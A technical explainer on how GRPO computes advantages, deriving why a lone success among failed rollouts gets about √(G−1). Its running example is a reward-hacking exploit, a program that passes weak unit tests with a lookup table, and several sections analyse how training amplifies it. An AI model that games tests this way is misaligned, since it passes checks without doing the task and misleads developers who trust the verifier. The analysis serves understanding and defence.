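# How large an advantage GRPO gives a single success among failed attempts

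## How group-relative training scores a batch of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Developers use it mostly to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result. The model makes several attempts at each training problem, and a checker scores them. GRPO compares each score with the average for that problem, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

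An attempt's score therefore depends on how the other attempts in its batch did. If every attempt passes, they all score zero. If only one of G attempts passes, it scores about √(G−1), whether it solved the problem or exploited a flaw in the tests.

### Rewards from an automatic checker

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A language model is a policy because, given a problem $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem that the model generates during training.

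Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost with a request for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Assigning a reward to the explanation means judging its clarity and helpfulness, which usually takes a second model trained on human preferences, whereas a few unit tests can score the function. Lambert's example has three: the function must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 otherwise, though some developers instead give partial credit for each test. In mathematics, a short script can extract the final answer from the response and compare it with the known one, regardless of the reasoning that came before it.

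The program that turns a rollout into a reward is called the verifier, and training on such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, who helped coin the name, recalls that the group first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because a checking function can accept many different solutions without comparing them to a single true answer.

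That flexibility leaves room for error, because a wrong program can pass a unit test. An exploit is a rollout that the verifier rewards even though it does not do the task. For example, a function could pass Lambert's three Fibonacci tests by returning 0, 1 and 55 for the tested inputs and nonsense for all others. Lambert considers models in these domains robust to over-optimization, which here would mean reward going up without the work getting better. How far that holds must depend on how thorough the tests are, and these tests cover only three inputs.

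### The policy gradient and its baseline

Given a rollout and its reward, the basic training step is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \bigl(R(y) - b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline to compare it with. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the weights to make this response more likely. The number in front of it sets how far to move, and a negative number reverses the direction. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so the step acts on every token.

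The formula follows from the goal of raising the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(y)$. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of this sum is $\sum_y R(y) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient equals the average of $R(y) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from the model. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the REINFORCE algorithm, which dates from 1992, estimates this average from a few sampled responses.

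The baseline does not appear in the derivation, and subtracting it looks at first like tampering with the goal. It is harmless on average. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the short proof, which for a single response comes to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so their gradients sum to zero. The one condition is that $b$ must not depend on which response was sampled.

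The baseline changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. For example, if a toy model's only parameter is its log-odds of success on one problem, and it succeeds half the time, the gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 for a success and −1/2 for a failure. Without a baseline, a success contributes 1 × 1/2 and a failure contributes nothing, so the estimates jump between 1/2 and 0 around a true value of 1/4. With $b = 1/2$, a success contributes 1/2 × 1/2 and a failure contributes (−1/2) × (−1/2), so every estimate equals the true value of 1/4.

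Subtracting a baseline does not always reduce noise. If the same toy model succeeds 90 percent of the time, subtracting 0.9 makes the estimates noisier, because the occasional failure now gets a large negative value. Still, Lambert says even simple baselines generally improve the learning signal substantially, and the high variance they are meant to reduce is worst where rewards are sparse.

The difference $R(y) - b$ is the rollout's advantage when $b$ is the model's expected reward on that problem. The term is also used more loosely for any number that multiplies the rollout's gradient. For right-or-wrong rewards, the expected reward is the success rate $p$, the probability that a single rollout on the problem earns the reward. Since $p$ is unknown, the trainer has to estimate it.

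### From a learned value model to the group average

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, the value model, which is trained alongside the policy. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticize the value model on two grounds. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed. It also has to predict the outcome at every token, which is hard to learn to do accurately because the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

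Their replacement needs no second network. For each problem the model generates a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average:

$$\mu = \frac{R_1 + \dots + R_G}{G}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(R_1 - \mu)^2 + \dots + (R_G - \mu)^2}{G}}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

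The group size $G$ counts every rollout, so a group of 16 with a single success has 15 failures. If 8 of the 16 pass, the rewards have a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/2, so each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. In any group with both passes and failures, the advantages average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Lambert lists this kind of rescaling, which practitioners call whitening, among the usual ways to help keep training stable.

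GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in a successful program the import statements are credited as much as the line that contains the idea. PPO can use its value model to compute a separate advantage for each token.

The formula above uses the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$ inside the square root. Bay and Yearick (2026) use the same version in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Some software uses the sample version, which divides by $G-1$ and makes every advantage about 3 percent smaller at $G = 16$. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on a rival to GRPO, gives the sample version for 0/1 rewards and notes that the two versions agree for large groups.

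The group mean violates the condition on baselines because it includes each rollout's own reward, but the effect is small. Bay and Yearick show that $R_i - \mu$ equals $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage computed using the mean reward of the *other* rollouts as the baseline, which satisfies the condition exactly. With 16 rollouts, using the group mean only multiplies every step by 15/16, which a slightly higher learning rate would undo. A constant factor can't undo the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ differs from problem to problem. The division changes how much weight each problem gets, and the Dr. GRPO variant drops it for that reason.

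GRPO's full objective also averages over the tokens of each response, adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and uses PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. As Lambert explains, clipping matters only when the trainer takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and with a single step the update is close to the plain policy gradient.

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 rollouts for each, updating it once per batch. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The rewards came from a learned reward model rather than an automatic verifier, so the original method did not assume 0/1 rewards, and its advantage formula accepts any list of numbers.

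### GRPO in 2026

Bay and Yearick call GRPO "the workhorse of current verifiable reasoning training", and technical reports support this description. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of released models, describes two rounds of GRPO, the first on mathematics, code and visual reasoning and the second on general chat and instruction following. In the second round, a language model judged each rollout against a list of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria the rollout met. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) applied GRPO to an agent that searches for information and writes up what it finds.

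Group sizes have fallen since DeepSeekMath, which used 64. Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as the convention. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) used 128 problems a step with 8 rollouts each, and otherwise kept the default GRPO settings of verl, a widely used training library. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) used 32 problems a step with 16 rollouts each. It called its method GRPO even though it subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the name alone does not establish which formula a training run used.

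Other methods keep the comparison within the group but change other parts of the algorithm. Lambert's comparison of algorithms includes two of these, GSPO and CISPO, which developers of very large models devised to reduce numerical instability. Both change how the update corrects for the difference between the current model and the slightly older one that produced the rollouts. GSPO calculates the advantage as GRPO does, including the division by the standard deviation.

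### One pass among sixteen

Suppose the model cannot yet solve a coding problem, and the trainer samples 16 rollouts. Fifteen are real attempts at a solution, and all of them fail the tests. The sixteenth passes without solving the problem, because the tests cover only the cases printed in the problem statement and the program returns the printed answers from a lookup table. The rewards are one 1 and fifteen 0s.

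The advantage formula uses only those sixteen numbers from the group. Bay and Yearick write that GRPO "does not decide truth by itself"; the checker supplies the rewards. The mean here is 1/16, so the lookup table gets a positive advantage and each honest failure gets a negative one. If the sixteenth program had been a real solution, the rewards and advantages would have been the same. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the training step also raises the probability of any reasoning in which the model planned the lookup table.

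Without the exploit, all sixteen rewards would be 0. Each would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent, and a group in which every rollout passes is silent too. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so software commonly adds a small constant to the denominator (0.0001 in Lambert's code) to avoid dividing by zero.

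Silent groups are a common problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) starts with a hard question on which all 8 rollouts fail, so the computing time spent on them produces no update. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook of training failures, lists within-group variance as the first thing to check when the reward stays at zero. DAPO discards silent groups and samples extra problems to fill the batch, while *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used no resampling. The developers of *Ministral 3* removed very easy and very hard problems before training, which would also remove many of the problems on which an exploit could be the only success.

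The exploit is the only success in the running example, and without it the group would provide no learning signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyzes how having a single success affects the noise in the update. When a group has several successes, the update averages their gradients, which partly cancels features peculiar to one of them. A single success is not averaged with others, so everything particular to that rollout, including the lookup table in this example, enters the update at full strength.

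## Algebra: the advantage of one success among failures

With one reward of 1 and fifteen of 0, GRPO's formula gives the passing program an advantage of √15, about 3.87, and each failing program about −0.26. For 0/1 rewards, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts passed and failed, so one short derivation covers every case.

### One success and G−1 failures

Let one rollout in a group of $G$ earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. The rewards add up to 1, so their mean is $\mu = 1/G$. The success lies $(G-1)/G$ above the mean, and each of the $G-1$ failures lies $1/G$ below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

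$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[\left(\frac{G-1}{G}\right)^2 + (G-1)\left(\frac{1}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{(G-1)^2 + (G-1)}{G^3} = \frac{(G-1)\,G}{G^3} = \frac{G-1}{G^2}.$$

The standard deviation is its square root, $\sigma = \sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing each distance by $\sigma$ cancels the $G$ in the denominators:

$$\hat A_{\text{success}} = \frac{(G-1)/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

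Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent derivation in an appendix to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, their study of why reasoning models write long answers.

Advantages in a group must sum to zero, and these do: the $G-1$ failures contribute $-(G-1)/\sqrt{G-1} = -\sqrt{G-1}$ in total, which cancels the success.

| Group size G | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
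|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.242 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.174 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.124 | 7.94 | −0.13 |

Going from 16 rollouts to 64 quadruples the compute needed for sampling and roughly doubles the advantage of a lone success. This doesn't necessarily double the size of the model's update, because the training step also averages over the group.

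In an evenly split group of 16, each success gets an advantage of 1, while a lone success gets 3.87 times as much for the same reward. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) opens its criticism of the formula with this comparison. The difference arises in two steps. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves 0.94 for a lone success and 0.5 for a success in the even group, a ratio of 1.88. It then divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies the first number by 4.13 and the second by 2, increasing the ratio by a further factor of 2.07. Dr. GRPO removes this division but still subtracts the mean, so it gives a lone success 1.88 times the advantage of a success in an even group.

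A single success gets the same advantage whether it is a lucky guess, an exploit or a real solution. Wang and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question with four options. A model that picks at random would get about 4 of 16 rollouts right, so a group with only one correct rollout has done worse than chance. That rollout may well have been a guess, but it still gets an advantage of 3.87.

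### Several successes, and a lone failure

When $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, the mean is $k/G$. For 0/1 rewards the variance is the mean times one minus the mean, so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each success lies $(G-k)/G$ above the mean and each failure $k/G$ below it, which gives

$$\hat A_{\text{success}} = \frac{G-k}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

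A success therefore has an advantage equal to the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. *SPPO* writes the same advantage as $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$, where $\hat p = k/G$ is the estimated success rate. The values for a group of 16 are as follows.

| Successes k | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
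| 7 | 1.13 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Suppose the model can already solve the coding problem some of the time, and the group contains the lookup table, six honest solutions and nine failures. Then $k = 7$, and the lookup table's advantage is $\sqrt{9/7}$, about 1.13, which is less than a third of the 3.87 it got as the only success. The six honest solutions also get 1.13 each, so they are not favored over the exploit. Even a single honest solution would lower the exploit's advantage to 2.65. An exploit gets its largest advantage on a problem that the model cannot otherwise solve, and its advantage stays positive as long as at least one rollout in the group fails.

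At $k = 0$ and $k = G$, every advantage in the group is zero. If the trainer also penalizes drift from a reference model, only that penalty then changes the weights. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it could not solve. The policy loss and the reward stayed at zero, but the model soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They think this happened because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty.

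The last row of the table mirrors the first. When 15 rollouts pass and one fails, the failure gets $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or −3.87, and each success gets only 0.26. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw groups move in this direction when they trained a small mathematics model with GRPO and compared the advantages of its rollouts at the start and after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, most rollouts had advantages at or slightly above zero, while the increasingly rare failures had large negative ones.

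Penalizing a lone failure this heavily is usually desirable, because the failure is a mistake. With a faulty verifier, it can go wrong in two ways. The verifier may reject a correct solution, for example because it cannot parse the answer, and if the rest of the group passes, that solution gets an advantage of −3.87. Or the exploit may have spread until 15 of the 16 rollouts use the lookup table. A genuine attempt that fails the tests is then the lone failure, and the training step pushes against it as hard as an earlier step pushed toward the first exploit.

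### What the training software computes

Discussions of GRPO often round the advantage of a single success to $\sqrt{G}$. That would be exact for one success and $G$ failures, but such a group has $G+1$ members. For a group of 16, the rounded value is 4 and the exact value is about 3.87.

Most software gives a slightly lower number again, because it uses the sample standard deviation. For a lone success the sample variance is

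$$s^2 = \frac{1}{G-1}\cdot\frac{G-1}{G} = \frac{1}{G},$$

so $s = 1/\sqrt{G}$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{(G-1)/G}{1/\sqrt{G}} = \frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

With the sample standard deviation, a single success in a group of 8 gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with 2.65 with the population standard deviation. For a group of 16, the values are 3.75 and 3.87. For a group of 64, they are 7.88 and 7.94, a difference too small to notice in a training run.

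The open-source libraries TRL and verl both use the sample standard deviation. As of April 2026, *grpo_trainer.py*, the GRPO file in Hugging Face's TRL, computed it with PyTorch's built-in function, which uses the sample version by default, and added 0.0001 to the result. As of July 2026, verl used the same function with a smaller constant, 0.000001. With rewards of 0 and 1, the constant has little effect on the advantage. In TRL, it lowers the advantage of a lone success in a group of 8 from 2.4749 to 2.4742.

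A setting can change the result far more than either detail. verl divides by the standard deviation by default, and switching this off gives the Dr. GRPO advantage, which is 0.94 for a lone success among 16 attempts. TRL can be set to divide by the standard deviation of the group, to divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch, or to skip the division. With the batch option, the advantage also depends on the other problems in the batch. If half of all rollouts in the batch pass, the batch standard deviation is about 0.5, and a lone success among 16 gets an advantage of about 1.9.

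verl also includes other ways to compute advantages from a group. Its leave-one-out method compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide, so a lone success gets exactly 1 at any group size. A variant of GRPO aimed at pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) gives a nonzero advantage only to the best rollout. It takes the gap between the best and second-best rewards and, by default, divides by the standard deviation. For a lone success that gives $1/(1/\sqrt{G}) = \sqrt{G}$, or 4 in a group of 16. If a second rollout passes, the gap is zero and nothing in the group gets an advantage. With 0/1 rewards this variant learns from lone successes and from nothing else, which looks like a risky choice where the verifier has holes.

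Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, derive the sample-version formula for a different purpose. They trained on problems where all eight rollouts pass, which normally gives no signal. One of their remedies was to add dummy rewards of 0 to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. With $n$ real successes and $m$ dummy failures, each success gets

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,(n+m-1)}{n\,(n+m)}}.$$

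Setting $n = 1$ and $m = G-1$ gives $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$ again. In Yang and colleagues' groups of eight successes, adding one dummy failure raises each success's advantage from 0 to 0.33, and adding eight raises it to 0.97. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7 over eight benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and between 32.4 and 36.6 with the padded groups. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, padding with three dummies raised the average from 28.9 to 30.7. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the dummy failures, which raise every success's advantage equally and carry no information about which responses were better.

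### The size of the reward drops out

Suppose a trainer multiplies every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and adds a constant $c$. The mean changes from $\mu$ to $a\mu + c$ and the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(aR_i + c) - (a\mu + c)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The advantages stay the same. Wang and colleagues score failures −1 instead of 0 and arrive at the same formula for $k$ successes.

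Tiny rewards therefore count as much as large ones. Suppose all eight rollouts fail a problem, and only one of them earns any reward, 0.01 for putting its answer in the requested format. That rollout gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it alone had solved the problem. The small constants in the software reduce this slightly. TRL gives 2.41, compared with 2.47 for a reward of 1, while verl's constant is too small to change the result at two decimal places. If the lone reward were 0.0001, TRL's constant would be larger than the standard deviation, and the advantage would fall to 0.65.

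Scale invariance also limits what a developer can achieve by reducing the reward for a suspected exploit. Suppose a detector flags the lookup table, and the trainer cuts its reward from 1 to 0.1. If the other fifteen rollouts all have rewards of 0, the lookup table still gets an advantage of +3.87. The cut works only when the group includes honest successes. If six of the other rollouts are honest solutions with rewards of 1, the mean is 0.38, and the cut lowers the lookup table's advantage from +1.13 to −0.59. On problems the model cannot solve, the exploit's reward has to fall below that of the honest failures. With a reward of −1, for example, the lookup table would get an advantage of −3.87.

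### Partial credit and the largest possible advantage

Many verifiers give more than two scores, for example the fraction of unit tests passed. In a group of eight with rewards 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.348, so the best rollout gets an advantage of 0.6875/0.348, about 1.98. If the other seven had all scored 0, its advantage would have been 2.65. The three half-credit rollouts get 0.54 each, and the four zeros get −0.90 each.

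A general formula shows where the reduction comes from. Let $d$ be the gap between the best rollout's reward and the average of the other $G-1$, and let $v$ be the variance of those others around their own average. The best rollout pulls the group mean up by $d/G$, so it lies $(G-1)d/G$ above that mean. The group's variance has one part due to the gap and one due to the spread among the others:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,d^2 + \frac{G-1}{G}\,v.$$

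Dividing $(G-1)d/G$ by the square root of this gives

$$\hat A_{\text{best}} = \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{\sqrt{1 + G\,v/d^2}}.$$

Partial credit therefore shrinks the top advantage only if the other rollouts' scores differ from one another. If the other seven had all scored 0.5, $v$ would be zero and the best rollout would still get an advantage of 2.65.

If the reward in the lookup-table example is instead the fraction of tests passed, the honest attempts can earn partial credit. Say the exploit passes every test, and of the fifteen honest attempts, five pass 60 percent, five pass 40 percent and five pass 20 percent. The exploit's advantage falls from 3.87 under all-or-nothing scoring to 2.62, which is still by far the largest in the group. The best honest attempts get +0.76 each, whereas all-or-nothing scoring would give them the same negative advantage as the other honest attempts.

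Adding several rewards together has a similar effect. Suppose one rollout in eight passes the tests and earns 1, and that rollout and three others also earn 0.5 for correct formatting. The passing rollout has a total of 1.5 and an advantage of 2.32. TRL and verl can also standardize each kind of reward separately within the group before adding them. The test reward then has a single success, so it contributes its full 2.47 (with the sample standard deviation) to that rollout's sum. Both libraries then rescale the totals over the whole batch.

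In the formula for the best rollout, the denominator is never less than 1, so no advantage in a group of $G$ can be larger than $\sqrt{G-1}$. By the same argument with the signs reversed, none can be lower than $-\sqrt{G-1}$. This is Samuelson's inequality, published by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1968. In its general form, no member of a set of $n$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ population standard deviations from their mean. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. A number reaches the limit only when all the others are equal, so a lone success among identical failures gets the largest advantage possible for its group size.

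The limit exists because an extreme reward also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. If a bug gave one rollout in a group of 16 a reward of a million, its advantage would be at most 3.87. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO's clipping rule does not lower this maximum, because it acts on changes in token probabilities and does not change the advantage.

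## Algebra: how far that one success moves the model

In a group of 16, a problem with a lone success moves the model about half as far as an evenly split one, if the gradients are of similar size. The lone success has an advantage of 3.87, but GRPO averages the training step over the whole group, and only one rollout has that advantage. In the evenly split group, eight successes have an advantage of 1 each, so their advantages add up to 8 rather than 3.87.

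### The update from a single problem

The per-problem update is the average, over one group, of each rollout's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. With $s_i$ for the gradient of rollout $i$, it is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i\, s_i.$$

Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the $k$ successes and $\bar s_-$ that of the $G-k$ failures. For 0/1 rewards and a group with at least one of each, Bay and Yearick prove that

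$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The proof needs only the advantages of successes and failures. Each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and the gradients of the successes sum to $k\bar s_+$, so together they contribute

$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;k\,\bar s_+ = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\bar s_+.$$

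Each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, and the failures contribute

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;(G-k)\,\bar s_- = -\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\bar s_-.$$

Adding the two lines gives the identity.

The update's coefficient is therefore $\sigma$, the same standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Subtracting the mean without dividing gives a coefficient of $\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma$ leaves $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is never more than 1/2, the division always enlarges the update, by a factor of $1/\sigma$. This factor is largest when $\sigma$ is smallest, but a group with a small $\sigma$ still has a small coefficient.

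GRPO's update already appears in this form in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, February 2026). *DisCO* (2025), which proposes a replacement for GRPO, gives the version for very large groups, with the true success rate $p$ in place of $k/G$.

For a lone success in a group of $G$ attempts, the coefficient is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or $(G-1)/G^2$ without the division by the standard deviation. For a group split evenly between successes and failures, it is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it, whatever the group size.

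| Group size G | Advantage of the lone success | Coefficient, GRPO | Coefficient, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 0.242 | 0.059 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 0.174 | 0.030 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 0.124 | 0.015 |

When a group contains exactly one success, the advantage rises roughly with $\sqrt{G}$ as the group grows, but the average divides it by $G$, so the coefficient falls. If the model exploits the checker once in 16 attempts, a group of 64 will contain four exploits on average, and the coefficient for $k = 4$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 60}/64 = 0.242$, the same as for one success in 16. A lone success in a larger group has a smaller coefficient because it is a smaller fraction of the group.

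### A batch of sixteen problems

Suppose a training step has 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. In fifteen of the groups, half the rollouts succeed. The last group contains the lookup table and fifteen honest failures. We assume for now that the gradient difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ has the same length for every problem.

The fifteen even groups each have a coefficient of 0.5, which adds up to 7.5, and the exploit's problem adds 0.242. Its share of the total is 0.242/7.742, or 3.1 percent, half of the 6.25 percent it would have if all 16 problems counted equally. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the even groups add up to 3.75 and the exploit's problem adds 0.059, a share of 1.5 percent.

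The absolute values of the advantages in this batch add up to 247.7. The lookup-table exploit accounts for 3.87 of that, or 1.6 percent, while a rollout in one of the even groups accounts for 0.4 percent. The exploit therefore counts about four times as much as a typical rollout, although its problem counts about half as much as a typical problem.

These shares also depend on the rest of the batch. If the attempts within each of the other fifteen groups all earned the same reward, those groups would contribute nothing, and the group containing the exploit would supply the whole policy gradient, with or without division by the standard deviation. That could easily happen early in training on a hard dataset, though DAPO's resampling prevents it.

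In the experiments of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the gradients of different problems were nearly orthogonal, so a step along one hardly changes the model's behavior on another. If that holds here, the fifteen ordinary problems do little to cancel the push toward the lookup table on the sixteenth, even though the exploit's share is only 3 percent.

In the toy model whose only parameter is its log-odds of success on that problem, $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is exactly 1, so each update raises the log-odds by the learning rate times $\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.2, an evenly split group raises them by 0.1, which takes the success rate from 50 to 52.5 percent. A lone exploit among 16 attempts raises them by 0.048. If the exploit rate was 1/16, or 6.25 percent, it rises to 6.54 percent.

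Relative to its starting point, the exploit rate grows by 4.6 percent, almost as much as the 5 percent on the even problem. Without the division, and with the learning rate doubled so that the even problem moves as before, the exploit rate grows by only 2.2 percent, to 6.39 percent.

For real models, Suk and Duan (2025) prove an approximate version of this rule in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*. When steps are small, the change in a problem's log-odds of success is close to the step size times the inner product of the update direction and the expected gradient difference. A single sampled exploit gives only a rough estimate of that difference, so a real update would usually raise the exploit rate less than the toy calculation suggests.

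### When gradient differences are not equally long

Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is literally true only when $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ has length 1, as in the toy model. Wang and colleagues are more careful. They explain in an appendix that the advantage multiplies a rollout's gradient, and say that they make no claim about the gradient's absolute size.

The assumption of equal lengths favors the evenly split groups, because averaging eight different gradients shortens the result and a lone success gets no such averaging. For an extreme case, suppose that all rollouts have gradients of the same length $L$, at right angles to one another. Squared lengths then add up, and since the squared advantages in any mixed group average 1,

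$$\|g\|^2 = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i^2\, L^2 = \frac{L^2}{G}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group an update of the same length, however many of its attempts succeed. The exploit's problem therefore supplies 6.25 percent of the summed length of the batch's updates, compared with 3.1 percent without the division. The lookup table alone accounts for 15/16 of its group's squared length.

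Rollouts on the same problem have a lot in common, so real groups probably lie between this case and the equal-length one. Much of the extra length is also noise. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* proves that the update's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the number of successes, other things being equal.

An exploit's gradient may be unusually large too. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the gradient from a single token is roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token with a probability of 1 percent therefore has a gradient about 20 times as large as that of a token with a probability of 95 percent. A rare exploit has to include at least one unlikely choice, such as the first line of the lookup table, though it may also include hundreds of predictable tokens.

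### Two meanings of "higher weight"

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, write that questions with low standard deviations "are given higher weights during policy updates". The comparison is with the same update before dividing by the standard deviation. The division multiplies the coefficient of a lone success among 16 attempts by 4.13 and that of an evenly split group by 2, but the evenly split group still has the larger coefficient.

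Others describe the same formula in the opposite way. *DisCO* uses the term "difficulty bias" for the *small* weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy questions. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, add up the absolute advantages in a group and get $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of successes. In a group of 16, the total is 16 when half the attempts succeed and 7.75 when only one does. They conclude that GRPO neglects hard questions. The arithmetic agrees in every case, but the baselines differ. Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with no division, while Dai and colleagues compare it with equal weight for every question.

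Dai and colleagues propose dividing by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean, which gives every mixed group the same coefficient. In one of their proposals, Heckel and colleagues divide by the success rate $k/G$, so that hard problems count more than evenly split ones. In the 16-problem batch, still assuming gradient differences of equal length, the four rules compare as follows.

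| The trainer divides by | Advantage of the lone exploit | Its problem's coefficient | Coefficient of an even group | Exploit problem's share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | 0.94 | 0.059 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 3.87 | 0.242 | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Mean absolute deviation (Dai and colleagues) | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Success rate (Heckel and colleagues) | 15 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 11.1% |

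In this batch, an exploit needs an advantage of more than 8 before its problem outweighs an evenly split one.

### Clipping

The identity describes the first update after sampling and leaves out PPO's clipping rule. That rule uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the rollout. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in a failed rollout stops once it falls below 0.8.

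On the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the step uses the full advantage of 3.87. If an update overshoots the clipping range, clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction but does not shrink the update itself.

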